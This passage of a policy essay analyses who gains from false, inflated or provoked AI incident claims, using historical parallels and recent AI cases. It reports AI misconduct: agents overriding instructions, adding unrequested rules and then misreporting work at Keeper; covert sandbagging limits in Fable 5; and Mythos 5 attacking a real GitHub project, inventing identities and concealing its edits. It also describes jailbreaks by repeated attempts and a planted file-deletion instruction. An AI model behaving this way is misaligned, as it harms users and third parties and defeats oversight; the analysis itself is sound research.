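| Cost of the operation | $100 million | $5 million |
| Chance of exposure | 50% | 30% |
| Cost of exposure | $1 billion | $200 million |
| Expected gain minus expected cost | $1.4 billion | $85 million |

The faked incident is much cheaper, but on these figures a state would still choose sabotage, because sabotage doesn't depend on anyone believing a story. The choice changes if the state expects severe retaliation. If exposed sabotage cost it $10 billion, the expected cost of $5.1 billion would exceed the expected gain of $2 billion, while the faked incident would still gain more than it cost. A false claim is therefore most useful to a state that fears escalation, but only as long as the target treats a faked incident as a minor offence. If exposure of the fake also cost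 $10 billion, the expected penalty of $3 billion would far exceed the expected gain of $150 million.

Better security at AI companies could push states toward making false claims about a rival's AI project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage keep the peace only while states can see into and interfere with each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to keep the technology from criminals and terrorists but weak enough to let rival states in. Stronger security would make sabotage harder, leaving a false claim as one of the remaining ways to halt a rival. It might also give an accused developer better records with which to refute the claim.

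Two things would limit what a state could gain. The US administration would probably suspect foreign involvement in a claim that helped a foreign country, and each exposed fake would lower q by making officials warier of the next claim. But an accused government may be unable or unwilling to clear its developers. *The Closing Window* predicts that major powers may refuse intrusive inspections of data centres or state-run research programmes, although it cites the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia as some precedent for inspections. A claimant could misrepresent a refusal as proof of guilt.

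### Activists

An activist who wants every developer to stop has little or nothing to lose from a halt. If the halt spreads from one company to the whole industry, the activist gains more, but a competitor loses because it has to stop too. A rule that makes everyone stop therefore discourages competitors from causing a false trigger, but may encourage activists to cause one.

Stopping one company would probably reduce risk less than an activist of this kind hopes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models laboratories that divide their resources between research, safety and customers. At the start, each one devotes 50% to research and the risk across the industry is 75%. If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06%, the share that all of them would choose under coordination, its rivals cut theirs only to 35% and the risk falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction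 in risk that a common rule at the same level would achieve. The percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and the model concerns voluntary restraint, but a halt forced on one company would leave the others with a similar choice.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) conjectures that the first company to stop lowers the danger to those still in the race, because fewer developers are working at the frontier, and so gives them a reason to continue for longer. A false claim is therefore much more useful to an activist if the trigger covers the whole industry, or if the claim is alarming enough to make governments extend the halt.

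Fines do little to deter an individual activist. Suppose she owns $100,000, would value an industry-wide halt as highly as $10 million of her own money, and thinks a false claim has a 1% chance of causing one. Her expected gain is worth $100,000. If the deception costs $10,000 and the chance of exposure is 30%, a fine of $200 million adds only $30,000 to her expected cost, because she cannot lose more than she has. Her expected gain exceeds her expected cost by $60,000. To deter her, the prospect of prison if she is exposed would have to seem as bad to her as losing another $200,000, and it might not to someone prepared to go to prison for the cause.

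Exposure would also harm the cause, which matters more to a sincere activist than to a mercenary. If the public learned that a campaigner had invented a disaster, people would be more likely to dismiss the next real one. Established organisations also have donors and a reputation to protect, so they have strong reasons to stay honest. It is harder to deter someone who acts alone and believes that catastrophe is close and that the damage to the movement will not matter.

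### Insiders

Employees could have any of these motives, hold a grievance, or be paid by a rival. They know which records an investigator would ask for and can describe real systems accurately, so c is lower and q higher than for an outsider with the same story. L depends on the person's contract, since an employee with many company shares would lose from a halt, and one about to leave without shares would not.

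Concern about the speed of AI development is common among these employees. According to Axios, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to back an international framework that could slow development. A developer therefore cannot assume that only insiders it has treated badly would welcome a halt. The signatories argued their case openly, however, and signing does not suggest a willingness to deceive.

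Schemes that protect and reward whistleblowers also change what an insider stands to gain. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret AI projects, and suggests the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme as a model for rewards. That programme gives informants 10% to 30% of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A $100 million sanction would bring a reward of $10 million to $30 million, which could make up for a lost career.

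For a dishonest insider, the reward adds to B, and anonymity lowers d. But the reward comes from sanctions that the authorities have collected, so a false claim would have to survive the investigation and any appeal. A halt can follow a claim within about a day, as it did with Fable, so an insider who wants the money needs a much better deception than one who wants the halt. Ordinary penalties should deter an insider who wants the money, because they have a career and savings to protect. Those penalties may do little against an insider who shares the lone activist's beliefs, or who is working for a foreign state that can offer a safe place to live.

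### Short sellers

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. The short seller profits if the price falls, whether or not anyone orders a halt, so here q is the chance that investors believe the claim for long enough to sell. A regulator might need days to check a report that the market reacts to in minutes. By the time somebody disproves it, the short seller may have closed the position.

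Suppose a short seller with a $100 million position against a listed developer makes a false claim that has a 20% chance of pushing the shares down by 10%. The gain would be $10 million if the claim worked, and $2 million on average. If the deception costs $200,000 and the chance of exposure is 30%, any penalty above $6 million would make it unprofitable on average. That is far less than the $317 million needed for the rival company in the first example. Trading also leaves records, so an investigator can look for people who bet on the fall shortly before the claim appeared. Financial penalties suit the short seller best of the five claimants, because the motive is money and the penalty can exceed the profit.

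A short seller would also have limited opportunity to profit from a scandal over one model. Anthropic was still private when the government suspended Fable, and such a scandal would move the share price of a conglomerate such as Alphabet or Amazon much less than that of a company focused on AI. A claim that frightened investors about AI in general would offer more opportunity. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a short seller could bet against the sector without harming any particular developer.

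### Why rivals disbelieve genuine warnings

Everyone in the industry can work out who would gain from a false alarm, and this affects true alarms too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analyses two competing laboratories. Each has an early warning system whose results the other cannot see, and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to its competitor.

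The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means that a system's present state depends on its past, so it can stay the same after conditions change. In the model, both laboratories wait for too high a level of risk before acting, because a laboratory that acts loses its position in the race. Even a compelling warning then doesn't lead them to act together. A laboratory that receives bad news has a reason to wait, and even less reason to go first if it expects its rival to wait too.

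The other result explains why sharing the evidence may not solve this. A laboratory that wants its rival to slow down can disclose only the evidence that makes the danger look worst. Its rival knows this and discounts what it receives. A warning based on selected evidence would be an inflated incident, and inflating incidents repeatedly makes honest warnings less believable too.

An example with invented figures, not the paper's, shows how much a competitor's motive to slow its rival can weaken the evidence from a warning. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. Its competitor would send a warning in 90% of cases where the danger is real and, by mistake, in 5% of cases where it isn't. After receiving a warning, the laboratory should put the chance of real danger at 67%. If the competitor would send a warning in half of the cases without danger, because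 it hopes to slow the laboratory down, the same warning raises the chance only to 17%. Now suppose the laboratory can run a check that never rejects a true warning and exposes 90% of false ones. A warning that passes the check brings the chance back to 67%.

This is why the paper concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. In the Fable dispute, which is a rough parallel, Anthropic could answer Amazon's finding by repeating the tasks on other models. Nobody could do this for a danger that appears only in the most advanced model, unless its developer gave others access, so the most important warnings may be the hardest to check.

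A competitor with comparable models is best placed to confirm a warning, but it also stands to gain most from a false one. This is a reason to have someone other than the nearest rival check warnings, or at least to have several parties check them. The paper applies its model to existing early warning systems to examine how much a laboratory could gain by misreporting, and offers a simplified way of scoring warnings. The scoring builds on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about scheming, in which an AI system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

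Making laboratories more transparent to each other doesn't always help them stop. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, quotes a paper which finds that faster news of a rival's behaviour can have opposing effects. It makes stopping first more attractive, because the rival will see it and may follow sooner, but a developer also loses less by continuing until the rival has visibly stopped. When trust is moderate, more transparency can at first eliminate the outcome in which both stop early. A developer might then still prefer to wait to see what its competitor does, even after receiving a genuine warning that it fully believes.

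## Fabricated and inflated claims

A false claim only has to be believed until somebody orders a halt. Typically, someone publishes a striking account, often with a photograph or screenshot, and other people copy it until it looks well supported. A second claimant then reports the same experience, and somebody with influence demands action. Often nobody checks the story against the original records, such as server logs or security footage, until after that demand.

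The second claimant matters a great deal because a second report looks like independent confirmation. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that an alleged danger is real, and that a report is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. One report raises the probability to about 9%. A second raises it to about 50%, but only if the second claimant knew nothing of the first. If the second claimant copied the first, it should stay at about 9%. The second claimant may still be honest, because people who have heard of a danger look for it and may find something that seems to fit.

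### The Pepsi syringes of 1993

In June 1993 a couple near Tacoma, Washington, said they had found a syringe in a can of Diet Pepsi, and a second report soon came from the same area. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised people in the region to pour Diet Pepsi into a glass before drinking it. Television networks carried the story, and within about a week there were more than 50 reports from 23 states.

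The FDA nevertheless advised against a recall because it saw no health risk in the first two cases and no connection between them. The later reports gave further reason for doubt, since the cans had been filled at different plants, some of them months apart, and a single tamperer could hardly have reached them all.

Pepsi's production line made the story of syringes in its cans even less plausible. The machines turned each empty can upside down, cleaned it, turned it back, then filled and closed it in about a second. Pepsi, the accused company, gave television stations footage of this, but the FDA could inspect the plants itself. A security camera in a Colorado shop also recorded a customer who appeared to slip a syringe into a can she had already opened, and a federal court later convicted her.

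David Kessler, the head of the FDA, announced on 17 June that the agency had not confirmed a single case of tampering. Some claimants had already withdrawn their stories. He reminded the public that falsely reporting tampering was a federal crime. By the end of the month authorities had arrested more than a dozen people. Some of the other claimants may have been honestly mistaken, since people do drop used needles into empty cans.

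The FDA was able to reject the claims quickly partly because people could protect themselves during the investigation by pouring the drink into a glass. This cost Pepsi far less than a recall, which would also have shown imitators that their stories worked.

The argument from geography would not apply to AI. Soft drinks come from many plants, but a developer usually serves the same model to customers everywhere, so a real flaw could produce reports from 23 states on the same day. The closest equivalent to the filling line is the developer's record of what the model did in a given session. If a claimant can identify the session, the developer can look it up, and an investigator with access can check the developer's answer. If the claimant ran a downloadable model on a private computer, that check is missing, because the only records may be the claimant's own.

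### Moltbook and the missing authors

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, is a case where the records were poor. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, presented it as a network where AI agents posted and people could only watch. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate its owner's computer and accounts. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which agents founded a religion, called for the end of humanity or discussed how to communicate without humans reading their messages.

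Harlan Stewart of MIRI looked into three widely shared posts about private communication between agents. He linked two to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third did not exist on the site. His finding is more credible because MIRI favours a halt, so it had little to gain from debunking frightening stories about AI.

The cloud security firm Wiz then found that outsiders could read Moltbook's database and alter its posts. The database listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners. The site also could not check whether an AI model had written a post, since a person could submit one the same way an agent did. Even the original records therefore could not prove who had written a post.

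Ning Li of Tsinghua University used another method in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). An OpenClaw agent running on its own visits Moltbook on a regular schedule, and human intervention makes the timing irregular. Li traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them, none of which was clearly autonomous. Three had the irregular timing that suggests human involvement, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to judge.

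These findings show that the famous posts were not good evidence of agents plotting by themselves, but they don't establish that people wrote all of them. Irregular timing can show that someone probably intervened, but not whether that person dictated the text or merely started the agent at an odd hour. Nor could anyone reliably say how much of the remaining material was spontaneous. An official who wanted to halt a model because of Moltbook would have had to prove both that a model produced the text and that nobody had asked for it.

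### The accusation that Claude sabotages AI research

In November 2026 several developers accused Anthropic's Claude models of deliberately sabotaging their machine-learning work. Nobody has proved that the models did so or that the developers invented their experiences.

It began on 24 November with a post by Pietro Schirano, an AI developer, that drew nearly 3 million views, according to MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026). Three days later a developer who posts as Astropulse published a comparison of two image models. Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, followed with an account based on his company's logs. His account appears in Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), a repost of a ZeroHedge article, so it is best treated as Keeper's version of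 events.

| Accuser | What he posted | Innocent explanation still open |
|---|---|---|
| Schirano | A statement that Claude undermines research "at every stage", and a tool that passes such work to OpenAI's or Google's models | Ordinary errors on hard tasks |
| Astropulse | Poor images from a model built with Claude after 24,000 training steps, beside better ones from a model built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000 | A bad design choice, or a second attempt that benefited from the first |
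| Kozloski | A timeline from work logs, messages and code history, with four redacted exhibits | A rule that Claude made up during the task and then applied too strictly |

All three accusers build AI products, but none runs a laboratory that competes with Anthropic at the frontier. Google and OpenAI stood to gain customers, and two of the accusers used audits by a Google model, Gemini Neon, as evidence. Astropulse had it audit his other projects, and according to the audit, Claude had harmed every one. Kozloski said he had simply told it to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code.

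An instruction like that encourages a positive answer. The obvious control would be to give Neon the same instruction for code written by people or other AI models. If it reported sabotage in 70% of Claude's projects and 65% of the others (invented figures), the audit would be almost no evidence against Claude. If the second figure were 5%, the accusation would deserve much more attention. Astropulse's claim that removing Claude's changes made his software 1.6 times faster is easier to test, since anyone with both versions could time them. But the speedup wouldn't by itself show sabotage, because incompetence also commonly produces slow code.

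Keeper's timeline is the most detailed evidence. According to it, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every preference members had listed about looks unless doing so reduced accuracy, and Claude agreed. Within about 90 minutes, two of Claude's helper agents had set aside ethnicity and skin tone, one of them because it considered ethnicity a "protected trait". Two days later, Claude assured an engineer that skin-tone preferences would stay. An agent deleted them within hours, even though another agent reviewing the work had said a human should decide. In November, Claude drafted a message telling the lead that every preference was included. Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely.

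If the logs are accurate, Claude disobeyed an instruction and misreported what it had done, which is a real incident. Calling it "sabotage" adds a claim about Claude's purpose that the timeline doesn't establish. Keeper's engineer chose the records and a competitor's model summarised them, so an investigator would need the complete logs.

Anthropic employee Edwin Arbus denied in a post on X that the company had trained Claude to sabotage work. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), a German article that compares his statement with Anthropic's documents, notes that the company had made no formal announcement by 28 November. Arbus thought many of the reports described overcaution, in which Claude keeps following rules it set for itself earlier in a long task. Keeper's account fits this description fairly well.

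He also made two admissions about limits in particular models.

- Fable 5 had hidden limits for its first two days, in June. Anthropic's own documentation said the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user, as Willison noted at the time. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that Claude is.) After researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage", it withdrew the policy on 10 June, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible.
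- Fable 5.2 has a limit that Anthropic built in through training. The company released the model on 9 November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to KIberblick, that announcement says Anthropic held back progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development, such as improving the architecture of language models. In those areas Fable 5.2 is about as capable as the cheaper Opus 5.5. The announcement says that ordinary machine-learning research is unaffected.

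Arbus attributed part of the uproar to screenshots of the outdated Fable 5 documentation. Such a screenshot misleads anyone who takes it for current policy, even though it is neither fabricated nor inflated, so an investigator should check its date as well as its authenticity.

The limit on Fable 5.2 cannot explain what happened at Keeper, where the records list Opus 5.5 as co-author of the change. It might explain some other complaints. Anthropic says its visible blocks on requests that could help build competing AI models can also catch harmless work. KIberblick adds that Anthropic cannot rule out users noticing the trained limit in work they consider ordinary. Because these restrictions could hinder competitors, Anthropic has a commercial interest in them as well as a safety argument for them.

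An earlier dispute is a reason not to dismiss users who lack proof. In the spring of 2026 developers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. They posted benchmarks and side-by-side outputs, and many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the tool to save money or free computing power for Mythos, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged changing a default setting but denied those motives. After weeks of implying that users were largely to blame, it admitted that its own engineering mistakes had caused the decline, according to Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026). The users were right about the decline, though the company's explanation did not support the motive they suspected.

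An independent tester could partly check the November accusations without Anthropic's help. The tester would give Claude and several other models the same tasks many times, some useful for AI development and some equally hard but unrelated to it, and graders would score the results without knowing which model produced them. If Claude did unusually badly only on the AI tasks, and worse than its published limits predict, ordinary error would be an unlikely explanation. The test couldn't show whether the company intended this. That would require Anthropic's training records, which no outsider has reported seeing.

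None of the three accusers is reported to have asked a regulator for a halt. Schirano wanted Anthropic "held accountable", and Astropulse said he would stop using its models until someone had provably fixed the problem. People were receptive to both partly because Anthropic really had hidden a limit five months earlier.

### When developers exaggerate their own incidents

A developer can also inflate an incident involving its own model. The report invites lawsuits and regulation, but it also makes the model look powerful and can help to win safety rules that established companies can afford more easily than their rivals can. Using safety rules this way is an example of the strategy of raising rivals' costs that Salop and Scheffman described.

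In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A month later Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people were using dubious studies to have open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta published such models, so he had an interest too. Several security researchers complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces, such as network addresses, that would have let other defenders look for the attack in their own systems.

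The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret, because an AI agent can send thousands of requests while a person makes a handful of decisions, including which organisation to attack. The attack looks almost autonomous when measured by the number of actions, even if the human operators were indispensable to the important decisions. Anthropic reported the percentage alongside an estimate that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Repeating only the percentage inflates the incident without saying anything false.

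Critics repeated the charge in September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had attacked real organisations during tests. One of them, the head of Domyn, an Italian company that develops its own AI models, told Axios that the two companies were overstating their incidents to obtain rules that would burden competitors. Domyn would be one of those competitors, so he had a reason to make the charge whether or not it was true.

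Dario Amodei answered the 2025 accusations by pointing out that SB 53, the California law that Anthropic had supported, exempted smaller companies from its main requirements. Anthropic's draft federal bill also leaves out smaller developers. These exemptions are a good answer for start-ups, but a weaker one for a large rival that is behind Anthropic and would have to meet the same requirements with less money. Customers may also come to expect the same precautions from exempt companies.

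Hugging Face detected the July intrusion itself, so OpenAI could not have invented it, and the first public account understated its scale. Anthropic's conduct over Claude Code also suggests that it was slow to admit a fault. These cases are too few to show whether developers more often overstate or understate incidents, but developers usually have strong reasons to understate them.

Neither reply rules out exaggeration. The best evidence of candour is detail that others can check. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) summarises Anthropic's July disclosure of three such breaches. In one, a model meant to attack a fictional company broke into a real website with the same name. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one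 of which belonged to a security company. The repository and the affected companies have their own records, so they could contradict Anthropic if it had invented or exaggerated the event. They cannot check its statement that the model took all this for part of a simulation, because that depends on Anthropic's own records and its interpretation of them.

Details that embarrass the company are also some evidence that its account is true. A story about an astonishingly capable model can serve as advertising, but a story about staff connecting a test to the open internet by mistake is much less useful for that purpose. Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign included some unflattering details, such as Claude overstating its findings and sometimes making up data. A company might still include a few such admissions to make the rest more believable, so they are weaker evidence than a victim's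 logs.

A developer that reports an incident promptly, before the victim or a journalist forces it to, and corrects its account whether the incident proves more or less serious, looks more candid than one that publishes a dramatic summary during a legislative debate and releases the records months later or never. A company that had just discovered a real danger would probably ask for rules, so the request alone isn't suspicious. It becomes suspicious if the proposed rule would not have prevented the incident, or would bind competitors while leaving the company's own practices untouched. Anthropic's visa applications, for instance, would be poor grounds for restricting open-source models, but they might be good grounds for requiring every developer, including Anthropic, to keep its tests off live government websites.

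## Staged and provoked incidents

When an incident is staged or provoked, even the original records support the claimant's account, so an investigator has to work out how much of the failure the system caused and how much the claimant caused.

### A scale of provocation

| What the person does | Invented example | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the system normally | A clerk asks an agent to tidy a folder, and it deletes the contents | How the product behaves for customers |
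| Sets a very hard or impossible task | A manager asks for figures from a database the agent may not open, and it guesses a password | How the product behaves under pressure that customers also create |
| Attacks it with the safeguards on | A tester tries thousands of requests until one yields a forbidden answer | How well the safeguards resist a determined user |
| Tests it with the safeguards off | A laboratory removes the filters to measure what the model can do | What the model might do if the safeguards failed |
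| Tampers with it | An employee secretly changes a chatbot's instructions | How well the developer controls changes to its product |
| Arranges the failure outright | An activist orders an agent to do damage and hides the order | Only that the agent obeyed |

The scale measures how much the person contributed, not whether the person was honest about it. A researcher who makes 20,000 attempts to get a forbidden answer and reports all of them has tested the safeguards, but a rival's consultant who makes the same attempts and reports the one success as a routine failure has provoked an incident. The system did the same thing both times, so no one applying a halt rule can distinguish the two cases without knowing what the claimant did. In the dispute over the Fable 5 jailbreak, Amazon at least presented its finding as the result of a test.

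A halt rule could reasonably count failures in the first three rows against the product on sale. Customers set impossible tasks and criminals keep trying, so a system that fails only under pressure will still fail in use. The authority should consider how much pressure it took when judging how serious the failure is. A failure with the safeguards off is evidence about the model, and matters most where somebody runs it that way, including inside the developer's own offices. It is a weaker reason to withdraw a product that has the safeguards. After tampering, the authority should stop the altered version and find out who altered it. An arranged failure shouldn't count against the developer at all.

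Eurasia Review's opinion article *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026 for training and testing advanced agents. The practices define a control incident as a significant action that breaks the limits on an agent's task or on human oversight, and that neither an operator nor an adversary directed. Tampering and arranged failures clearly fall outside that definition. Adversarial testing is harder to classify, because someone who tempts an agent into breaking a limit hasn't quite directed it to do so.

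### Why the number of attempts matters

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same request, so anyone can find a rare failure by asking often enough. Suppose each attempt has a chance p of producing the failure and the attempts are independent. The chance of avoiding it every time in N attempts is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a claimant who makes 20,000 attempts has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one failure. The right-hand column of the table assumes a filter stops 99% of failures, which lowers the rate to 1 in a million.

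| Attempts | Failure rate 1 in 10,000 | Failure rate 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 20,000 | 86% | 2% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 9.5% |

If each attempt costs two cents, 20,000 attempts cost $400, so provoking an incident can be far cheaper than fabricating one convincingly. The formula also understates a skilled person's chances, since someone who learns from each refusal improves their odds.

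Reports of a rare failure can mislead the public even if everyone is honest. If 200 people each try something 100 times, they make 20,000 attempts in total. If only one of them sees a failure, that person may not know about the other 199, who have nothing to post.

A rare failure can still be serious. If ordinary requests carried the same risk of 1 in 10,000, a service handling 10 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 failures a day. Needing many attempts to provoke a failure therefore does not excuse the developer. But without the number of attempts, nobody can estimate how common the failure is.

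A report should also state which safeguards were on, because the two columns above describe the same model. It should disclose discarded trials too. Suppose a tester runs 40 scenarios 500 times each, sees one failure in total, and describes only the scenario that produced it. A reader would estimate the failure rate at 1 in 500, when the rate across all trials was 1 in 20,000. The tester may have had good reasons for dropping the other 39 scenarios, but the reader can't judge those reasons without knowing the scenarios were run.

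Anthropic gave figures of this kind for its own incidents. It searched for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, covering roughly 141,000 transcripts at first and about 481 million later. Software picked out 9.2 million of those for Claude to review. The company found four incidents and no others of similar severity. The totals show how extensively it searched, but they don't give a failure rate, because many transcripts probably offered the model no chance to reach a real system and because Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models.

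### Demonstrations filmed for the public

On 17 November 1992 the NBC programme *Dateline* showed a car striking a General Motors pickup truck, which burst into flames. The segment was about trucks from the 1970s and 1980s whose fuel tanks were mounted outside the frame, where critics thought a side impact was likely to rupture them. NBC did not tell viewers that its contractors had fitted the trucks with devices to ignite any escaping fuel.

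A tip led GM to people who had attended the test and to the wrecked trucks. GM concluded that the crash had not punctured the tank, that the truck had an ill-fitting fuel cap, and that NBC had understated the speed of the collision. NBC first defended the segment. GM sued for defamation on 8 February 1993, and the next day the programme's presenters read an apology on air. NBC paid GM about $2 million towards the cost of its investigation, and the president of NBC News resigned within weeks. NBC's side had maintained that a broken headlight, not the devices, lit the fuel. Viewers could not judge that claim because they did not know the devices were there.

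The rigged test provided little evidence about whether the trucks were dangerous. Federal investigators pursued that question separately, and in October 1994 Transportation Secretary Federico Peña announced an initial finding that the trucks had a safety defect. The government closed the case that December without a recall, after GM agreed to spend about $51 million on safety programmes. It would have been a mistake to order a halt based on NBC's film, or to drop the investigation because NBC had cheated.

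The Dawn Project's films of Tesla cars are closer to adversarial testing. Dan O'Dowd, who founded and funds the project, is chief executive of Green Hills Software, which sells operating systems for cars and other machines whose failure is dangerous. In August 2022 the project released an advertisement in which a Tesla running a trial version of the company's Full Self-Driving software repeatedly hit a child-sized dummy on a test track.

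Tesla demanded that O'Dowd withdraw the videos, calling them defamatory and arguing that the tests misused and misrepresented its technology. The project refused. Some reviewers doubted that the software had been on during parts of the footage, and the project published more footage and signed statements to show that it had been. Critics also pointed to Green Hills' customers in the car industry. Tesla tells drivers to stay attentive and be ready to take over, which matters for who is to blame in a crash but doesn't explain why the car failed to stop.

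Neither side's evidence settled how often Tesla's software would hit a child. A fund manager with a stake in Tesla filmed his own car stopping for a dummy and then for his children, which led the US road safety agency to warn people against testing cars on real children. Short films from either side leave out the number of runs and the abandoned set-ups. When Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 to correct the software, the regulator cited other failures, such as driving straight on from a turn-only lane. A demonstration by an interested party may be a good reason for a regulator to run its own trials, with a set-up that both sides have seen in advance.

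### Tampering with the product

In July 2025 someone outside Amazon planted an instruction in the company's AI coding assistant, Q Developer, telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version to users of the assistant's extension, which had nearly a million installs. The person told the technology site 404 Media that the instruction was deliberately defective, and that the aim was to expose weak security and see whether Amazon would admit to it. Amazon said that an error in the code had stopped the instruction from running and that no customer resources were affected. It replaced the version with a corrected one.

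If the instruction had worked, a user would have seen an AI agent wipe a computer for no apparent reason. Anyone who showed only the damage could have presented the agent as out of control, although it would have been following an order. The incident would have been staged, but it would also have exposed a real weakness in how Amazon accepted changes to its software. Withdrawing that version dealt with the weakness users faced, which halting the underlying model would not have done.

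xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, offered tampering as its own explanation in May 2025. Its chatbot Grok had begun to answer unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions early on 14 May without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, in breach of company policy. It did not name the person. Three months earlier, a senior xAI employee had blamed a colleague for an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

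Outsiders could not check the May account. It may well have been true, but Musk had made similar claims about South Africa himself, so people had reason to wonder who wanted the change. This explanation helps a developer by moving the blame from the company to one employee, but it should not help much. If one person could change what Grok told millions of users without review, the company had lost control of its product, whether or not that person had permission.

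xAI responded with measures that make such claims easier to check. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, require review before anyone changed them, and set up round-the-clock monitoring. When Grok praised Hitler that July, reporters could find a recent addition to the published text which told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. This time xAI blamed an update of its own.

### The UK institute's runs of July 2026

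The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models in July 2026, according to its *Incident Report*. Each agent had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute left the internet on so agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

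The worst sequence of actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. It tried to insert malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software, and invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. The conduct began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped every run within an hour.

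Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of the 10 runs down to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

At a rate of 21%, the failure was common enough that ten runs would give the institute a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

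The comparison also suggests that the test conditions were not the whole cause. If all the models had been equally likely to misbehave, the chance of nine or more of the 10 bad runs coming from Mythos 5 would have been about 1 in 3,000. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which may have affected some models more than others. The clean records of the other five models are limited evidence of good behavior, because those models averaged about nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of completing nine runs cleanly.

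Eurasia Review rightly warns against treating the 10 runs in 122 as a failure rate for products on sale. The institute says nobody can buy the models in the configurations it tested.

### Whether a test failure should count against the developer

Anthropic could argue that the institute created the conditions for the failure. The institute chose to open the internet and turn off the classifiers, and it did not tell the agents to stay off the live internet or avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. The institute accepts that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour. Willison wrote in his summary that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies".

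Developers give testers unfiltered access voluntarily, and they might stop if any test failure could lead to a halt. The regulator would then learn less about the most capable models, which it most needs to understand. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic has already kept one model out of the institute's programme.

The reply is that a provoked failure is still a flaw. Nobody told Mythos 5 to invent identities, and the institute notes that agents misbehaved in some runs even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record of the attack, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

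The model's apparent belief that it was in a simulation is a poor excuse too. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test for the institute. They found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The model never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real.

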